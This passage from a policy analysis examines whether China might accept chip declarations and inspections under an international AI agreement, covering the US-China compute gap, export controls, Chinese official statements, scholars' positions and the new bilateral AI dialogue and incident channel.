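China trails the United States in computing capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

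The gap in computing capacity gives China reasons both to accept and to resist monitoring. An equal limit on training would require the United States to give up more capacity, and Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would sacrifice the American lead. The test ban, by contrast, preserved an American advantage in test data. China might therefore accept more intrusive checks for an AI agreement than it did for the test ban.

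On the other hand, a register of China's chips would reveal exactly how far behind it was and could also serve as a list of targets. The draft encourages governments to concentrate their chips in fewer places, partly so they would be easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. Losing a few large sites would hurt China more than the United States, much as a first strike threatens a small nuclear force more than a large one.

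Some of China's computing power is also outside the country. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It wanted to stop Chinese developers from using data centres abroad over the internet, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Unlike chemical companies, AI developers can move their work abroad by renting chips over the internet, and inspectors in China would miss those chips unless the host countries had also joined the agreement.

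### What Beijing has said and done

Chinese leaders have called for international rules on AI since at least 2023. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their main statements. In October 2023 the foreign ministry supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring" and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. In September China's main cybersecurity standards body warned about self-improving AI.

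None of the statements in MIRI's collection offers to declare chips or admit foreign inspectors. MIRI wants an agreement with these measures and was looking for encouraging evidence, so it would probably have included such an offer if it had found one. Xi's mention of "monitoring" could refer to a purely Chinese system.

Some Chinese scholars go further. Dong argues that the two countries can cooperate before they rebuild trust, and points to the seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections of the Cold War. She wants independent, continuous checks that do not reveal a model's weights. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, recommends research on verification that both sides can trust. According to the paper, finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more testing and talks with both governments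 and industry.

Others set conditions familiar from the test-ban talks. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai said that China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She wanted reciprocity and a narrow focus on serious risks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges and joint exercises instead. These scholars do not speak for the government, but their views fit its past insistence on common rules.

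The official talks have barely touched verification. The two governments held one round on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where, according to ChinaFile, foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. Later that year they agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They did not formally discuss AI risks again until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue.

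In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and planned another exchange for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching announcements from the White House and China's State Council. Three days after the summit's outcome became public, China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

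On 10 November, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep humans in control (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not mention counting chips or visiting data centres. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so China is not the only obstacle to stronger checks.

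An incident channel is much less intrusive than any of the measures in the draft treaty, because each government decides what to report and when, and the other cannot verify it. China's agreement to the channel is therefore weak evidence that it would accept inspectors. A better early test would be a joint trial in which each country let the other's engineers count the chips in one commercial data centre. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends gradual confidence-building before discussing red lines, and such a trial could be part of that. If Washington offered the trial and Beijing refused, the refusal would be early evidence against the prediction about declared commercial data centres.
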